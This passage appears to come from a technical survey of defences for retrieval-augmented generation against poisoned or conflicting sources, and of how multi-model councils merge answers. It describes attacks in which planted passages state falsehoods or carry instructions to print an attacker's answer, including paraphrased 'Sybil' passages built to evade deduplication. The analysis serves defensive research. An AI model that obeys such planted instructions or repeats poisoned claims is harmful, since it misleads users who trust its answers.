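An attacker can publish a page just to make a RAG system repeat what it says. The methods described so far don't account for this, because they treat retrieved passages as honest, even if some are mistaken. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) consider two forms of this attack in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The planted passage may state a falsehood, for example that the highest mountain is Mount Fuji, or it may contain an instruction to print the attacker's answer. According to *TriShieldRAG* (2026), PoisonedRAG, a well-known attack of the first kind, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with five planted documents.

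RobustRAG, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, has the model answer from each passage separately, so a planted passage cannot affect the answers from the others. It then combines the answers, limiting the influence of any one by removing those that few passages support. This may also remove an answer from an honest source in the minority.

The defence assumes an attacker who knows the question, the model and every detail of RobustRAG. The attacker can plant up to *k*′ passages, with any wording and in any position, among the *k* that the search returns. Each planted passage pushes a genuine one off the end of the list.

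### Keeping the keywords that several passages share

RobustRAG has two versions. The first counts keywords:

1. The system divides the passages into groups, by default with one passage in each, and the model answers the question from each group. The system sets aside replies of "I don't know" and calls the number of remaining replies *n*.
2. Software extracts the keywords from each reply, mainly nouns, names, numbers, adjectives and adverbs, along with phrases made of neighbouring keywords. A keyword counts once per reply, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it within a passage.
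3. The system counts how many replies contain each keyword and keeps the keywords that reach a threshold, min(α*n*, β).
4. The model receives the question and the surviving keywords, without the passages, and writes the final answer.

Here α is the share of replies that must contain a keyword, and β is a cap on the number required. Suppose α is 0.3, β is 3, and the model writes "The bridge opened in 1931" from A, B and C and "The bridge opened in 1934" from D. The threshold is the smaller of 0.3 × 4 and 3, which is 1.2. "Bridge" has four votes and "1931" has three, so both reach the final prompt, but "1934" has only one vote and is left out.

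As with rank fusion, the model that writes the final answer never receives the minority year. But here the system has already extracted 1934 from D, so it has a record of both years before it deletes one.

### Voting on each word

The second version works with next-word probabilities, as RePlug does. At each step, it adds up the probabilities from all the groups, giving each group equal weight, and compares the two words with the highest totals. If the top word leads by more than a margin, η, the system writes it. Otherwise, the system writes the word the model would choose without any passages, which an attacker cannot influence by planting passages.

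Suppose again that, for each passage, the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the year in that passage and 0.1 to the other year. The total is 2.8 for 1931 and 1.2 for 1934, a lead of 1.6. With η at 0 or 1, the system writes 1931. With η at 2, it falls back on the model's memory, which might supply 1931, 1934 or some other year. In that case, the system responds to the disagreement by ignoring all the sources, and it still gives the reader a single year.

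For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set the margin η to 0, so the system falls back on memory only after an exact tie. For biographies, they tried margins of 1 and 4 with ten passages.

### What the guarantee covers

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG reduces to a majority vote. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages, one of them planted by an attacker. If six of the nine genuine passages support the correct answer and three support another, the planted passage can only narrow the vote to six against four. If the genuine passages split five to four, the planted one can force a tie. The correct answer is therefore guaranteed to win if its lead among the genuine passages is greater than the number of planted ones.

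Free-text answers need more work, because an attacker could write infinitely many different passages. But each planted passage adds at most one vote to any keyword, and at most 1 to the total probability of any word. This leaves a limited set of possible final answers for many questions, and a certification algorithm can go through them. It scores each against a reference answer and returns the lowest score, τ. The theorem states that this value is correct:

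score(*r*′, reference answer) ≥ τ, for every answer *r*′ that RobustRAG could give after an attacker plants *k*′ passages

For short answers, the score is 1 if the reply contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A τ of 1 therefore means no attack of that size can remove the correct answer.

Xiang and colleagues consider the task feasible only if useful passages outnumber malicious ones, since otherwise even a person could not answer reliably from the passages alone. The theorem still holds when most passages are malicious, but τ can then be zero. In their tests, certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were malicious.

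The certification algorithm also requires the reference answer and a set of passages known to be honest. Researchers can use it to measure how many test questions are safe, but developers cannot use it in a working system to show users whether a particular answer is safe.

### Results with one planted passage

Xiang and colleagues used Google Search to retrieve ten passages for each of 100 current-events questions from the RealtimeQA dataset. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B. "Certified" is the share of questions for which the algorithm proved that no single planted passage could remove the correct answer.

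| Method | Correct, no attack | Certified | Correct, planted instruction | Attack success, planted instruction | Correct, planted falsehood | Attack success, planted falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69% | None | 5% | 66% | 16% | 80% |
| Keywords | 71% | 38% | 72% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Word probabilities | 62% | 37% | 57% | 5% | 56% | 11% |

The keyword version answered 72 percent of the questions correctly under both attacks, but the proof covers only 38 percent. The attacks failed on the other 34 percent, but a better attack might succeed. On the multiple-choice version of the dataset, where the system only has to count votes for fixed options, certified accuracy was 71 percent.

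According to the paper's summary, RobustRAG cut attack success from over 90 percent to about 10 percent. Those figures apply to planted instructions given to Llama-2-7B. On RealtimeQA, the success rate fell from 97 percent to 12 percent with the keyword method and 5 percent with the word-probability method. On Natural Questions, it fell from 93 percent to 10 percent and 6 percent, respectively.

An attacker who can rewrite an existing passage removes an honest vote and adds a false one. Against that attack, the keyword version's certified accuracy on RealtimeQA was 28 percent. Larger groups also weaken the guarantee, because one planted passage can spoil a whole group's answer. However, larger groups help the model when there is no attack. With three passages per group, the word-probability version matched the undefended system's accuracy. RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long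 as ordinary RAG.

### A planted passage or the only correct one

RobustRAG counts how many passages support each answer, and that count is the same whether D is a forgery or the only correct source. With A, B and C in place, the threshold of 1.2 prevents any single planted passage from getting another year into the final prompt, which protects the reader if D is a forgery. But if D is the only correct source, the threshold ensures that the reader gets the wrong year.

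Lowering α lets in more minority evidence, honest or planted:

| Passages that yield an answer | Votes a keyword needs, α = 0.3 | Votes a keyword needs, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 |

This matters for the bridge because the main description of the experiments gives α as 0.2, although an appendix gives 0.3. At 0.2, the threshold is 0.8 and "1934" reaches the final prompt. An earlier version of the paper used 0.3 and reported different results for the keyword version on the same model and dataset. Accuracy without an attack was 59 percent in the earlier paper and 71 percent in the later one, certified accuracy was 45 and 38 percent, and attack success was 7 and 15 percent. A stricter threshold should produce all three differences, though other settings may have changed too.

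Even if 1934 reaches the final prompt, the answer may omit it. The prompt lists words without their sources, describes them as suggestions from experts, and asks for a concise answer, which can lead a model to leave out one side.

When the votes come from three complete pipelines instead of four separate passages, D might get none, because branch 3 may settle on 1931 before the count.

How often a minority is right depends on the task. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) studied groups of debating language models, which split two to one on 39.1 percent of samples across six benchmarks. The minority was right in 25.5 percent of those splits, so a majority vote was the better choice, but it lost a correct answer on about one in ten of all samples. Among retrieved passages, the minority could be right more or less often, especially if many of the passages are copies.

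### Copied and coordinated passages

RobustRAG's guarantee assumes a limit on the number of corrupted passages, not the number of attackers. If an attacker plants passage A and two honest sites repeat its claim in B and C, three of the four bridge passages give the false year, 1931. Isolating the passages does not help, because B and C repeated A's claim before the search began, so 1931 still wins the vote three to one.

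Collapsing copies before the vote would change the result. With only A and D left, the threshold is 0.6 and both years reach the final prompt. But an attacker can keep planted passages from being collapsed by wording them differently. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) uses a language model to write six passages for each question, all supporting the same wrong answer, and RobustRAG would count them as six votes. ("Sybil" is the security term for one party posing as many.)

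*GuardRAG* (2026) treats close agreement as a warning sign. It clusters the retrieved documents by meaning and removes clusters that look coordinated. In the bridge example, it could remove A, B and C and keep D, the opposite of RobustRAG's choice. According to the paper, closely related honest documents can look like a coordinated attack, and the method is less reliable when only a few planted documents appear. The paper does not resolve how to distinguish coordination from honest agreement.

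### Removing contradictions

*ReliabilityRAG*, by Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, replaces the keyword count with an explicit search for contradictions.

Three of its authors also worked on RobustRAG, and they criticise the earlier method for losing too much information when it reduces answers to keywords. The new system still gets a separate answer from each passage, but a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives their full text to the model that writes the final answer. If two sets are equally large, it uses the one with higher-ranked passages.

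In the bridge example, A, B and C agree and D contradicts them, so the system keeps those three and drops D. If it first removed the duplicates, A and D would tie, and it would keep the higher-ranked page. Either way, the system detects the conflict but leaves it out of the prompt.

The proof assumes that attackers control at most a fifth of the passages and that the contradiction detector makes few errors. Any contradiction found between two honest passages counts as an error, even if the passages really do disagree. Under these assumptions, the chance of keeping a malicious passage shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows.

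Shen and colleagues compared the methods on RealtimeQA with ten passages, one containing a planted instruction. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Method | No attack | Planted passage ranked first | Planted passage ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | No defence | 64% | 49% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG, keywords | 56% | 53% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 68% | 60% |
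| GPT-4o-mini | No defence | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | RobustRAG, keywords | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

ReliabilityRAG did better than RobustRAG in every column. The gap was wider for biographies, where reducing answers to keywords loses more of the content. Without an attack, Mistral-7B scored 73.5 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG and 58.6 with RobustRAG. RobustRAG's 56 percent on RealtimeQA is below the 71 percent reported in the RobustRAG paper, possibly because Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the answers instead of checking whether the text contained the reference answer.

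Xiang and colleagues do not rely on search rank or date because attackers can manipulate both. Shen and colleagues disagree about rank. They argue that search engine developers have spent more than two decades learning to resist manipulation, so a high rank is some evidence of reliability. That may be true for commercial web search, but a rarely visited archive record could rank low for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

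A system can also rate the source directly. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies a passage's ranking score by a reliability rating. In a voting system that used such ratings as weights, 1934 would win only if the archive's weight exceeded the combined weight of A, B and C. If the system first collapsed the copies, the archive's weight would need to exceed only A's.

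### Majorities of subsets and audited claims

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes the majority over combinations of passages instead of over answers. The system turns every subset of, for example, three passages into a vector and finds the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the subsets. It then averages the passages in the subset at the centre. This method requires far fewer runs of the language model than voting over answers. Its guarantee holds only if more than half of the subsets are free of planted passages. With eight passages and subsets of three, one planted passage leaves 35 of the 56 subsets clean, but two leave only 20.

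With Mistral-7B and a fifth of the passages planted, attacks on three datasets succeeded 1 to 3 percent of the time against PRA-RAG and 9 to 24 percent against RobustRAG. But RobustRAG gave more correct answers under attack on all three datasets. On HotpotQA, it answered 56 percent of questions correctly, compared with 37 percent for PRA-RAG. RobustRAG took about 26 seconds per question, and PRA-RAG took about 6.

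Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, keep the retrieved text away from the model that writes the answer. One model converts the documents into short structured claims, another part of the system audits the claims, and the final model sees only those that pass. The audit gives each claim a risk score:

risk = influence × (1 − support)

Influence measures how much the answer changes when the system removes the claim. Support is the share of claims from other documents that agree with it. The system rejects any claim with a risk above 0.65. In the bridge example, two of the three other claims agree with A, so its risk cannot exceed one third. No other claim agrees with D, so its risk equals its influence. The system therefore rejects D if it changes the answer much, and is likely to reject a lone document that would correct a widespread error.

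Across five datasets, Yu and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 27.5 percent with no defence, 14.3 percent with RobustRAG and 2.1 percent with Cordon-MAS. RobustRAG's worst result was 44 percent, on the scientific claims in SciFact. When there was no attack, Cordon-MAS declined to answer 40 percent of questions, but it was more often right when it did answer, so its overall share of correct answers was about 49 percent, close to the undefended system's 53 percent. Its main weakness was against planted documents that supported one another, which got past the audit 70.3 percent of the time.

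### When mentioning a claim counts as a failure

Most of these studies judge a defence by its attack success rate, but that rate depends on what counts as success. Xiang and colleagues count any reply that contains the attacker's answer as a success. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared this rule with a language model's judgement of whether the reply endorsed the answer. They tested adapted versions of the defences on Llama-3-8B with five retrieved passages. One defence, TrustRAG, filters suspicious passages and uses the model's memory to settle conflicts. The table covers 100 Natural Questions queries, with one planted passage available for each.

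| Defence | Replies containing the attacker's answer | Replies judged to endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |
| Prompt urging caution about unreliable evidence | 70 | 55 |

RobustRAG comes first by one measure and TrustRAG by the other. The prompt urging caution made matters worse by both.

On HotpotQA, the keyword method removed the attacker's answer from 15 replies and introduced it into 15 others, so the number of replies containing it stayed at 60. This may be partly because HotpotQA questions require facts from two pages, and a model that reads one passage at a time can't combine them.

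TrustRAG also removed the attacker's answer from 20 HotpotQA replies and introduced it into 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of replies and found that in 14 of the 20 apparent new failures, the reply mentioned the planted claim only to question or reject it. The string-matching rule therefore penalises systems for telling readers about a conflict. If D were the planted passage, the reply "Three pages give 1931, but an archive record gives 1934" would count as a successful attack, and so would a reply that called the archive record a forgery.

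## Merging finished answers from several pipelines: RAG Ensemble and Model Council

RobustRAG combines answers that each come from one passage or a small group of passages. Answers from complete pipelines may already omit one side of a conflict between sources. Whether the aggregator can recover that side depends on what else it receives.

### How RAG Ensemble works

*Revisiting RAG Ensemble* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes RAG Ensemble, a method for merging the output of complete RAG systems. It sends a question to several systems and collects each system's answer and retrieved passages. In the generation version, a language model receives all of this in one prompt and writes a new answer. In the selection version, the same model picks one of the existing answers.

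Suppose that all three branches in the bridge example answer 1931, including branch 3, which retrieved the archive record, D. Selection can then only return 1931. Generation could still return 1934, because D, which gives that date, is in the merging model's prompt. But the prompt holds nine retrieved results and three answers, and 11 of these 12 items give 1931. Its instructions are to give reasoning and then a single final answer in a box, and they don't mention disagreement. Even if the model discussed 1934 in its reasoning, an application that displayed only the boxed answer would hide the conflict.

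### Generation, selection and the best single system

Chen and colleagues tested five systems at a time on 500 questions from each of four datasets. They ran the experiment once with a Llama model and once with a Qwen model. 2Wiki questions require facts from several pages, TriviaQA has quiz questions, ARC has multiple-choice science questions, and WikiASP asks for summaries. The systems included RePlug; Iter-RetGen, which alternates between searching and writing; and R1-Searcher, which was trained by trial and error to run its own searches. The table gives F1 scores, which measure word overlap between an answer and the reference answer.

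| Dataset | Best single system, Llama | Generation, Llama | Selection, Llama | Best single system, Qwen | Generation, Qwen | Selection, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | 55.8 | 56.0 | 31.5 | 57.9 | 64.5 | 43.5 |
| TriviaQA | 67.1 | 72.2 | 64.0 | 66.8 | 65.8 | 63.2 |
| ARC | 67.6 | 62.5 | 52.1 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 69.0 |
| WikiASP | 23.1 | 18.7 | 18.0 | 23.1 | 19.8 | 17.1 |
| Average for one method across all four | 51.7 | 52.4 | 41.4 | 49.3 | 55.1 | 48.2 |

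Generation had the highest average with both models, but a single system beat it in four of the eight comparisons: on WikiASP with both models, on ARC with Llama and on TriviaQA with Qwen. Its lead over R1-Searcher, the best single system on average, was only 0.7 points with Llama. With Qwen the lead was 5.8 points, but more than half of that came from WikiASP, where R1-Searcher scored just 6.1. Choosing the best single system for each dataset in advance would have given an average of 53.4 with Llama, higher than generation's, and about 54.5 with Qwen, slightly lower.

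Selection did much worse than generation. On 2Wiki with Llama, one of the five systems scored 55.8, but the answers the model selected scored 31.5, barely more than the 28.7 that a random choice would average. The model evidently couldn't identify the right answer. The comparison may have unfairly favored generation, since its prompt included the passages, while the paper describes selection as a choice among the candidate answers.

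As with merged databases, readers can trace an existing answer to its origin more easily than a new one. These scores don't measure that benefit of selection.

The pipelines were also less independent than their different designs suggest. They used the same search model and copy of Wikipedia, and most ran on the same language model. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave three language models identical documents and had a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, merge their answers. The merged answers had an average F1 score of 39.2, compared with 35.6 for the best of the three models and 33.7 for Llama-3.1-8B alone. Merging several models' readings of the same documents can therefore improve an answer, but it adds no new evidence about a disputed fact.

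### Whether merging favours stronger systems

Chen and colleagues suggest that the merging model tends to rely on the stronger systems when their performance varies widely. When they plotted the answers as vectors, the merged answers on 2Wiki and WikiASP lay closer to those of Self-RAG and RePlug than to those of Iter-RetGen and Search-o1, a system that searches while it reasons. If the model does rely on stronger systems, it might also favour the more reliable side of a conflict.

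| System | Position relative to merged answers | F1 on 2Wiki | F1 on WikiASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG | Close | 24.0 | 15.7 |
| RePlug | Close | 20.0 | 21.7 |
| Iter-RetGen | Far | 20.2 | 23.1 |
| Search-o1 | Far | 23.6 | 16.0 |

The paper's scores, shown here for Llama, don't support the claim. On WikiASP, the merged answers resembled those of the weakest system, Self-RAG, and differed from those of the best, Iter-RetGen. On 2Wiki, the two systems close to the merged answers averaged 22.0, and the two distant from them averaged 21.9.

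The explanation also doesn't fit the ARC results. The researchers found no clear preference there, even though Search-o1 gave an exactly correct answer 26.8 percent of the time and RePlug 84.4 percent. The plots may reflect similarities in length or style instead of reliance on a system's information. They give no reason to expect a merging model to identify the more reliable side.

### The entropy argument and its no-conflict condition

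The paper also offers a theoretical reason why merging should help, based on entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for RePlug. The argument compares the evidence from all the systems with the evidence from any one of them, and it assumes an ideal merging model that extracts everything useful and ignores the rest. There are two cases:

1. The model keeps all the useful evidence from the one system. The other systems can then only add to it.
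2. The model discards some of that evidence. By assumption, it does so only if the other systems supply at least as much useful information as it loses.

In both cases, the merged evidence is at least as informative, which gives the conclusion:

entropy(answer, given the evidence from all systems) ≤ entropy(answer, given the evidence from one system)

Chen and colleagues state that this argument holds only if the external knowledge contains no conflicting information, such as both "the sky is blue" and "the sky is green". The argument therefore doesn't apply to questions on which merging could hide a disagreement. The second case also assumes much of what the argument is meant to prove.

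The bridge example shows what goes wrong without the condition. Suppose the merging model starts with no preference between 1931 and 1934, and treats each passage as independent evidence that favors the year it gives by nine to one.

| Passages | Probability of 1931 | Probability of 1934 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.47 bits |
| A and D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| A, B and D | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.47 bits |
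| A, B, C and D | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 bits |

Adding D to A raises the entropy, contrary to the conclusion above. It should rise, because D shows that the year is in dispute. (More evidence can't increase an ideal reader's uncertainty on average over many questions, but it can on a particular one.) Adding B and C then lowers the entropy to 0.10 bits, although these copies contain no new evidence.

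Entropy measures only how concentrated the probabilities are, so it would be the same if the two years swapped probabilities. Chen and colleagues nevertheless equate lower entropy with better accuracy. If the bridge opened in 1934, adding the copies reduces the probability of the correct year from 50 to 1 percent while also lowering the entropy.

This flaw doesn't affect whether the test scores are valid. But the tests compared each answer with a reference answer and didn't measure whether the systems' sources conflicted or whether the merged answer reported the conflict.

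### Merging an answer from memory with one from documents

The finished answers can also come from different kinds of knowledge. In *Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model answer once from memory and once from retrieved documents, aiming to combine the fluent structure of the first answer with the facts of the second.

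Their system, GuarantRAG, splits the document answer into segments that each contain one fact. As the model writes each word of the final answer, the system finds the segment closest in meaning to the sentence in progress and adds a vector representing that segment to the model's internal state. This steers the next word towards the retrieved fact. The researchers call this joint decoding, and they compared it with three alternatives on Natural Questions, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA. The scores average several measures of how closely a reply matches the reference answer.

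| Method | How it merges the two answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model reads both answers and writes a combined one | 67.6 |
| Averaged segments | The system represents each segment by the average of its words' vectors | 69.7 |
| Attention | The system steers each word with a weighted mixture of segments | 71.0 |
| Joint decoding | The system uses the closest segment, represented by its final token | 71.7 |

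According to the paper's text, joint decoding beats attention by an average of 2.7 points, but the table shows a lead of 0.7. Even the smaller lead is doubtful, because the paper's detailed results for joint decoding on the same three datasets average 71.0, which would make the two methods equal.

The gap between prompting and the other methods is larger. This is relevant to RAG Ensemble, which also merges through a prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that contradictions between the two answers may confuse the model. The comparison used one model with 8 billion parameters, so a larger model might handle the prompt better.

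When memory and documents conflict, GuarantRAG favours the documents without weighing the two sides. Its training treats the document text as the preferred response and the memory answer as the rejected one, although Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the memory answer is sometimes correct. This resembles the database strategy "Trust your friends", which always prefers a chosen source. If a model remembered 1934 but the search returned only A, B and C, the method would push the answer towards 1931. Zhao and colleagues also warn that such seamless merging may make it harder to tell where information came from.

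They also examined how ordinary RAG fails, using GPT-4o and 500 questions that required specific facts. They judged that 67.3 percent of the replies failed to integrate the retrieved information properly. In 19.1 percent of those failures, or about 13 percent of all replies, the model had combined facts from different documents in ways the documents did not support.

### Generated text against retrieved text

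An aggregator that receives both answers and passages compares text written by a model with text found by a search. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested how models of the time handled this mixture. Each model read two short texts about a question, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one written by a language model. The test included only questions for which exactly one of the two texts, read alone, led the model to the correct answer.

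On Natural Questions, GPT-4 answered 91.3 percent correctly when the generated text was right, but only 17.7 percent when the retrieved text was right. The researchers randomised the order of the two texts and kept them about the same length, so neither order nor length explains the gap. The models also preferred text written by other models to retrieved text, though usually less strongly than they preferred their own.

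The researchers identified two factors behind the model's preference for generated texts. These texts resembled the question more closely, often repeating its wording. They were also complete, whereas retrieved passages may begin or end in the middle of an explanation. When the researchers cut the generated texts in a similar way, the preference weakened but didn't disappear. Agreement with the model's memory wasn't the main cause, since the preference remained when both the generated and retrieved texts contradicted that memory.

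Both factors could affect RAG Ensemble. "The bridge opened in 1931" answers the question directly, while the archive record might be a fragment that gives the date in old-fashioned language. The merging model could therefore give more weight to an answer than to the passages behind it. However, the 2024 experiment used older models and tested background texts instead of finished answers, so the preference may be smaller today.

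### Model Council

In February 2026, the search company Perplexity launched Model Council, which sends a question to three language models at once, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. Alicia Shapiro summarises the company's description in *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*, an article for AiNews. A fourth model, the synthesiser, reviews the three answers, resolves discrepancies "where possible" and writes one answer that shows where the models agree and differ. The company presents agreement as a reason for users to proceed with more confidence, and disagreement as a reason to investigate.

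This design improves on RAG Ensemble's single boxed answer because it is meant to report disagreement. CIOL, a technology news site, also reports that the output keeps some of the differences visible. But neither description explains how the synthesiser determines that a discrepancy is resolved, or whether the reader still learns about it. If two models answered 1931 and one answered 1934, the synthesiser might report the split or give only 1931. Shapiro's article gives no figures for how often this happens.

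Microsoft released a similar feature for its research agent, Researcher, in March 2026. As gauravanand (2026) explains in the Microsoft blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI each write a complete report. A third model then summarises where the reports agree, where they diverge and what each contributes. According to Microsoft's user instructions, the feature keeps both full reports. If the summary leaves out a disagreement, readers can still find it by comparing the reports, though few may want to read two long ones.

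The blog post also reports a gain of 7.0 points on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks. That result is for a different feature, Critique, in which a second model revises the first model's draft, so it is not evidence about Microsoft's council.

### How much of a lone answer survives

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, tested a council of their own design on the same 100 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answered without searching. A fourth model, Grok 4.6, wrote detailed notes on the claims, agreements and conflicts in the three answers. A separate run of Grok then wrote the final answer from the notes alone. A DeepSeek model scored the answers against 3,934 criteria, such as whether they contained a particular fact.

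The council scored 70.98, compared with 70.52 for Claude, 64.81 for GPT and 62.65 for Gemini. The difference between the council and Claude was well within the margin of error, and each outscored the other on 49 tasks.

The researchers also counted how often the merged answer satisfied a criterion, grouped by how many of the original answers had satisfied it. They compared the council with direct fusion, in which Grok read the three answers and merged them in one step.

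| Original answers that met the criterion | Criteria | Met by the council's answer | Met by direct fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,585 | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| 2 | 582 | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| 1 | 419 | 51.1% | 43.7% |

About half of the good points that only one model had made were missing or weaker in the council's answer, even though the analyst's instructions stated that agreement alone doesn't establish truth. The other models had probably omitted most of these points rather than contradicted them, so the table doesn't measure how much the council suppresses conflict. It does show that a correct point is much more likely to disappear when only one model makes it.

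Some of the loss may also be noise in the scoring, because a point counts as lost if its rating drops from 3 to 2 on a scale of 0 to 4. But when the researchers counted only ratings of 4, the share that survived was similar, at 54.9 percent.

The council's lead over direct fusion is less certain. The council scored 1.87 points higher across all 100 tasks, but 1.69 points lower on the 68 tasks for which both methods used the same recorded version of Grok. The clearer benefit of the notes is that a person can inspect them. On a task about New Zealand's steel market, the analyst's notes to the writer included the instruction, "Do not combine into a false average without stating methods." On a task about insurance for journalists, the notes recorded a decision to leave out a ranking of insurers because nobody had compared the wording of their policies. The reader would see this reason only if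 the application displayed the notes.

### Why agreement between models is weak confirmation

Language models learn from overlapping text and tend to make the same mistakes, so three of them are more likely to agree on a wrong answer than three independent models would be. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

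Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of this pattern. If the key is wrong, good models will all give the correct answer and appear to share an error.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in newer models. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each judge was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

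effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation)

For three judges, the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, so a unanimous vote from these models gave less evidence than two independent judges would. The formula doesn't measure accuracy, and the majority was still right 93.3 percent of the time. Adding weaker open models to a group of six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83, because the weaker models made different mistakes.

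These judges compared pairs of responses and did no retrieval, so the correlation might differ for search questions, but studies of other tasks also found that models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that checking one model's work with a model from another family did not reduce the overlap in their errors.

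According to *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), voting improves accuracy when models make different errors, because the wrong answers are spread out and the right one gets the most votes. But voting can't reveal an error that every model shares.

Models can also agree because they retrieve the same pages. If three models with completely different training all find pages A, B and C, they may all answer 1931. A council would then present a year that comes from one source as the unanimous finding of three models. Disagreement is often more informative than agreement, because if two models give incompatible years, at least one must be wrong.

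To detect shared sources, a council would have to compare the pages the answers draw on as well as the answers. Microsoft's version gives readers some of what they need to do this, since each full report has its own citations. But readers would notice the problem only if they followed the citations far enough to find that B and C had copied from A.

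## Sorting or debating conflicting documents: Astute RAG and MADAM-RAG

Merging finished answers in a council can hide disagreement among the underlying sources. Astute RAG and MADAM-RAG look for disagreement earlier, among the retrieved documents. Astute RAG has one model group the documents that agree and then choose between the groups. MADAM-RAG assigns each document to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, and lets the agents revise their answers in light of the others' conclusions. Both methods record the competing answers along the way, so they could report a conflict. But their final instructions are to give the correct answer or answers, with no requirement to report the disagreement.

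### Astute RAG: sort the documents, then choose

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *ASTUTE RAG*, were mainly concerned with conflicts between retrieved documents and model memory. Their method has three steps:

1. The model writes down what it remembers about the question as a short passage, or says that it doesn't know. By default it writes at most one passage.
2. It reads this passage together with the retrieved documents, each labelled as memory or external. It summarises documents that agree as one group, puts conflicting ones in separate groups and discards irrelevant ones.
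3. It proposes an answer for each group, gives each answer a confidence score and selects one.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's own passage wrongly named Zachary Levi, while four retrieved documents named Jason Lee. The model chose Lee, with a confidence of 95 percent, over Levi, with 25 percent. The scores add up to more than 100 percent, so they are ratings rather than probabilities of competing answers.

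For the bridge question, the model should find nothing in memory. It would put A, B and C in one group and the archive record, D, in another. The comparison can take into account how often an answer appears and whether several sources confirm it, and both favour 1931. The prompt includes no instruction to check whether the pages copied from one another. In the experiments, software extracted only the selected answer, so the user would get "1931". Displaying only that answer suppresses the conflict, but an application could resolve it openly by also displaying the groups and the reason for the choice.

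The Astute RAG paper tested the method on 1,042 short questions, each with ten passages from Google Search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 54.5 percent correctly from memory, 55.5 percent with ordinary RAG and 61.7 percent with Astute RAG. Memory and retrieval conflicted on 19.2 percent of the questions. Memory was right in 47.4 percent of these conflicts and retrieval in 52.6 percent, so always trusting the same side would fail about half the time. Astute RAG picked the right answer in about 80 percent of these conflicts. This is good evidence that it can settle conflicts between memory and documents, but answering the bridge question requires choosing between documents, which the figure doesn't measure.

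Most of the improvement may come from adding the memory passage and filtering out irrelevant text, rather than from the grouping. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, those two steps raised the score from 53.7 percent for ordinary RAG to 57.9 percent, and the full method reached 59.2 percent. Removing the labels for memory and external sources lowered the full method's score to 58.6 percent.

### MADAM-RAG: one agent per document

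Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, wanted a system that would include different answers when each is correct and leave out wrong ones. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, one document may give 1963 for the basketball player and another 1956 for a professor of the same name. A good answer includes both years, but leaves out 1998 if a third document gives that as the basketball player's birth year.

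Their method, MADAM-RAG (Multi-agent Debate for Ambiguity and Misinformation in RAG), works in rounds:

1. Each agent answers the question from its own document alone and explains its answer.
2. An aggregator, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads all the replies and writes a joint answer with an explanation.
3. Each agent reads the joint answer and its own document, then keeps or changes its answer. The aggregator writes a new joint answer from the replies.
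4. The debate ends after three rounds, or earlier if no agent changes its answer.

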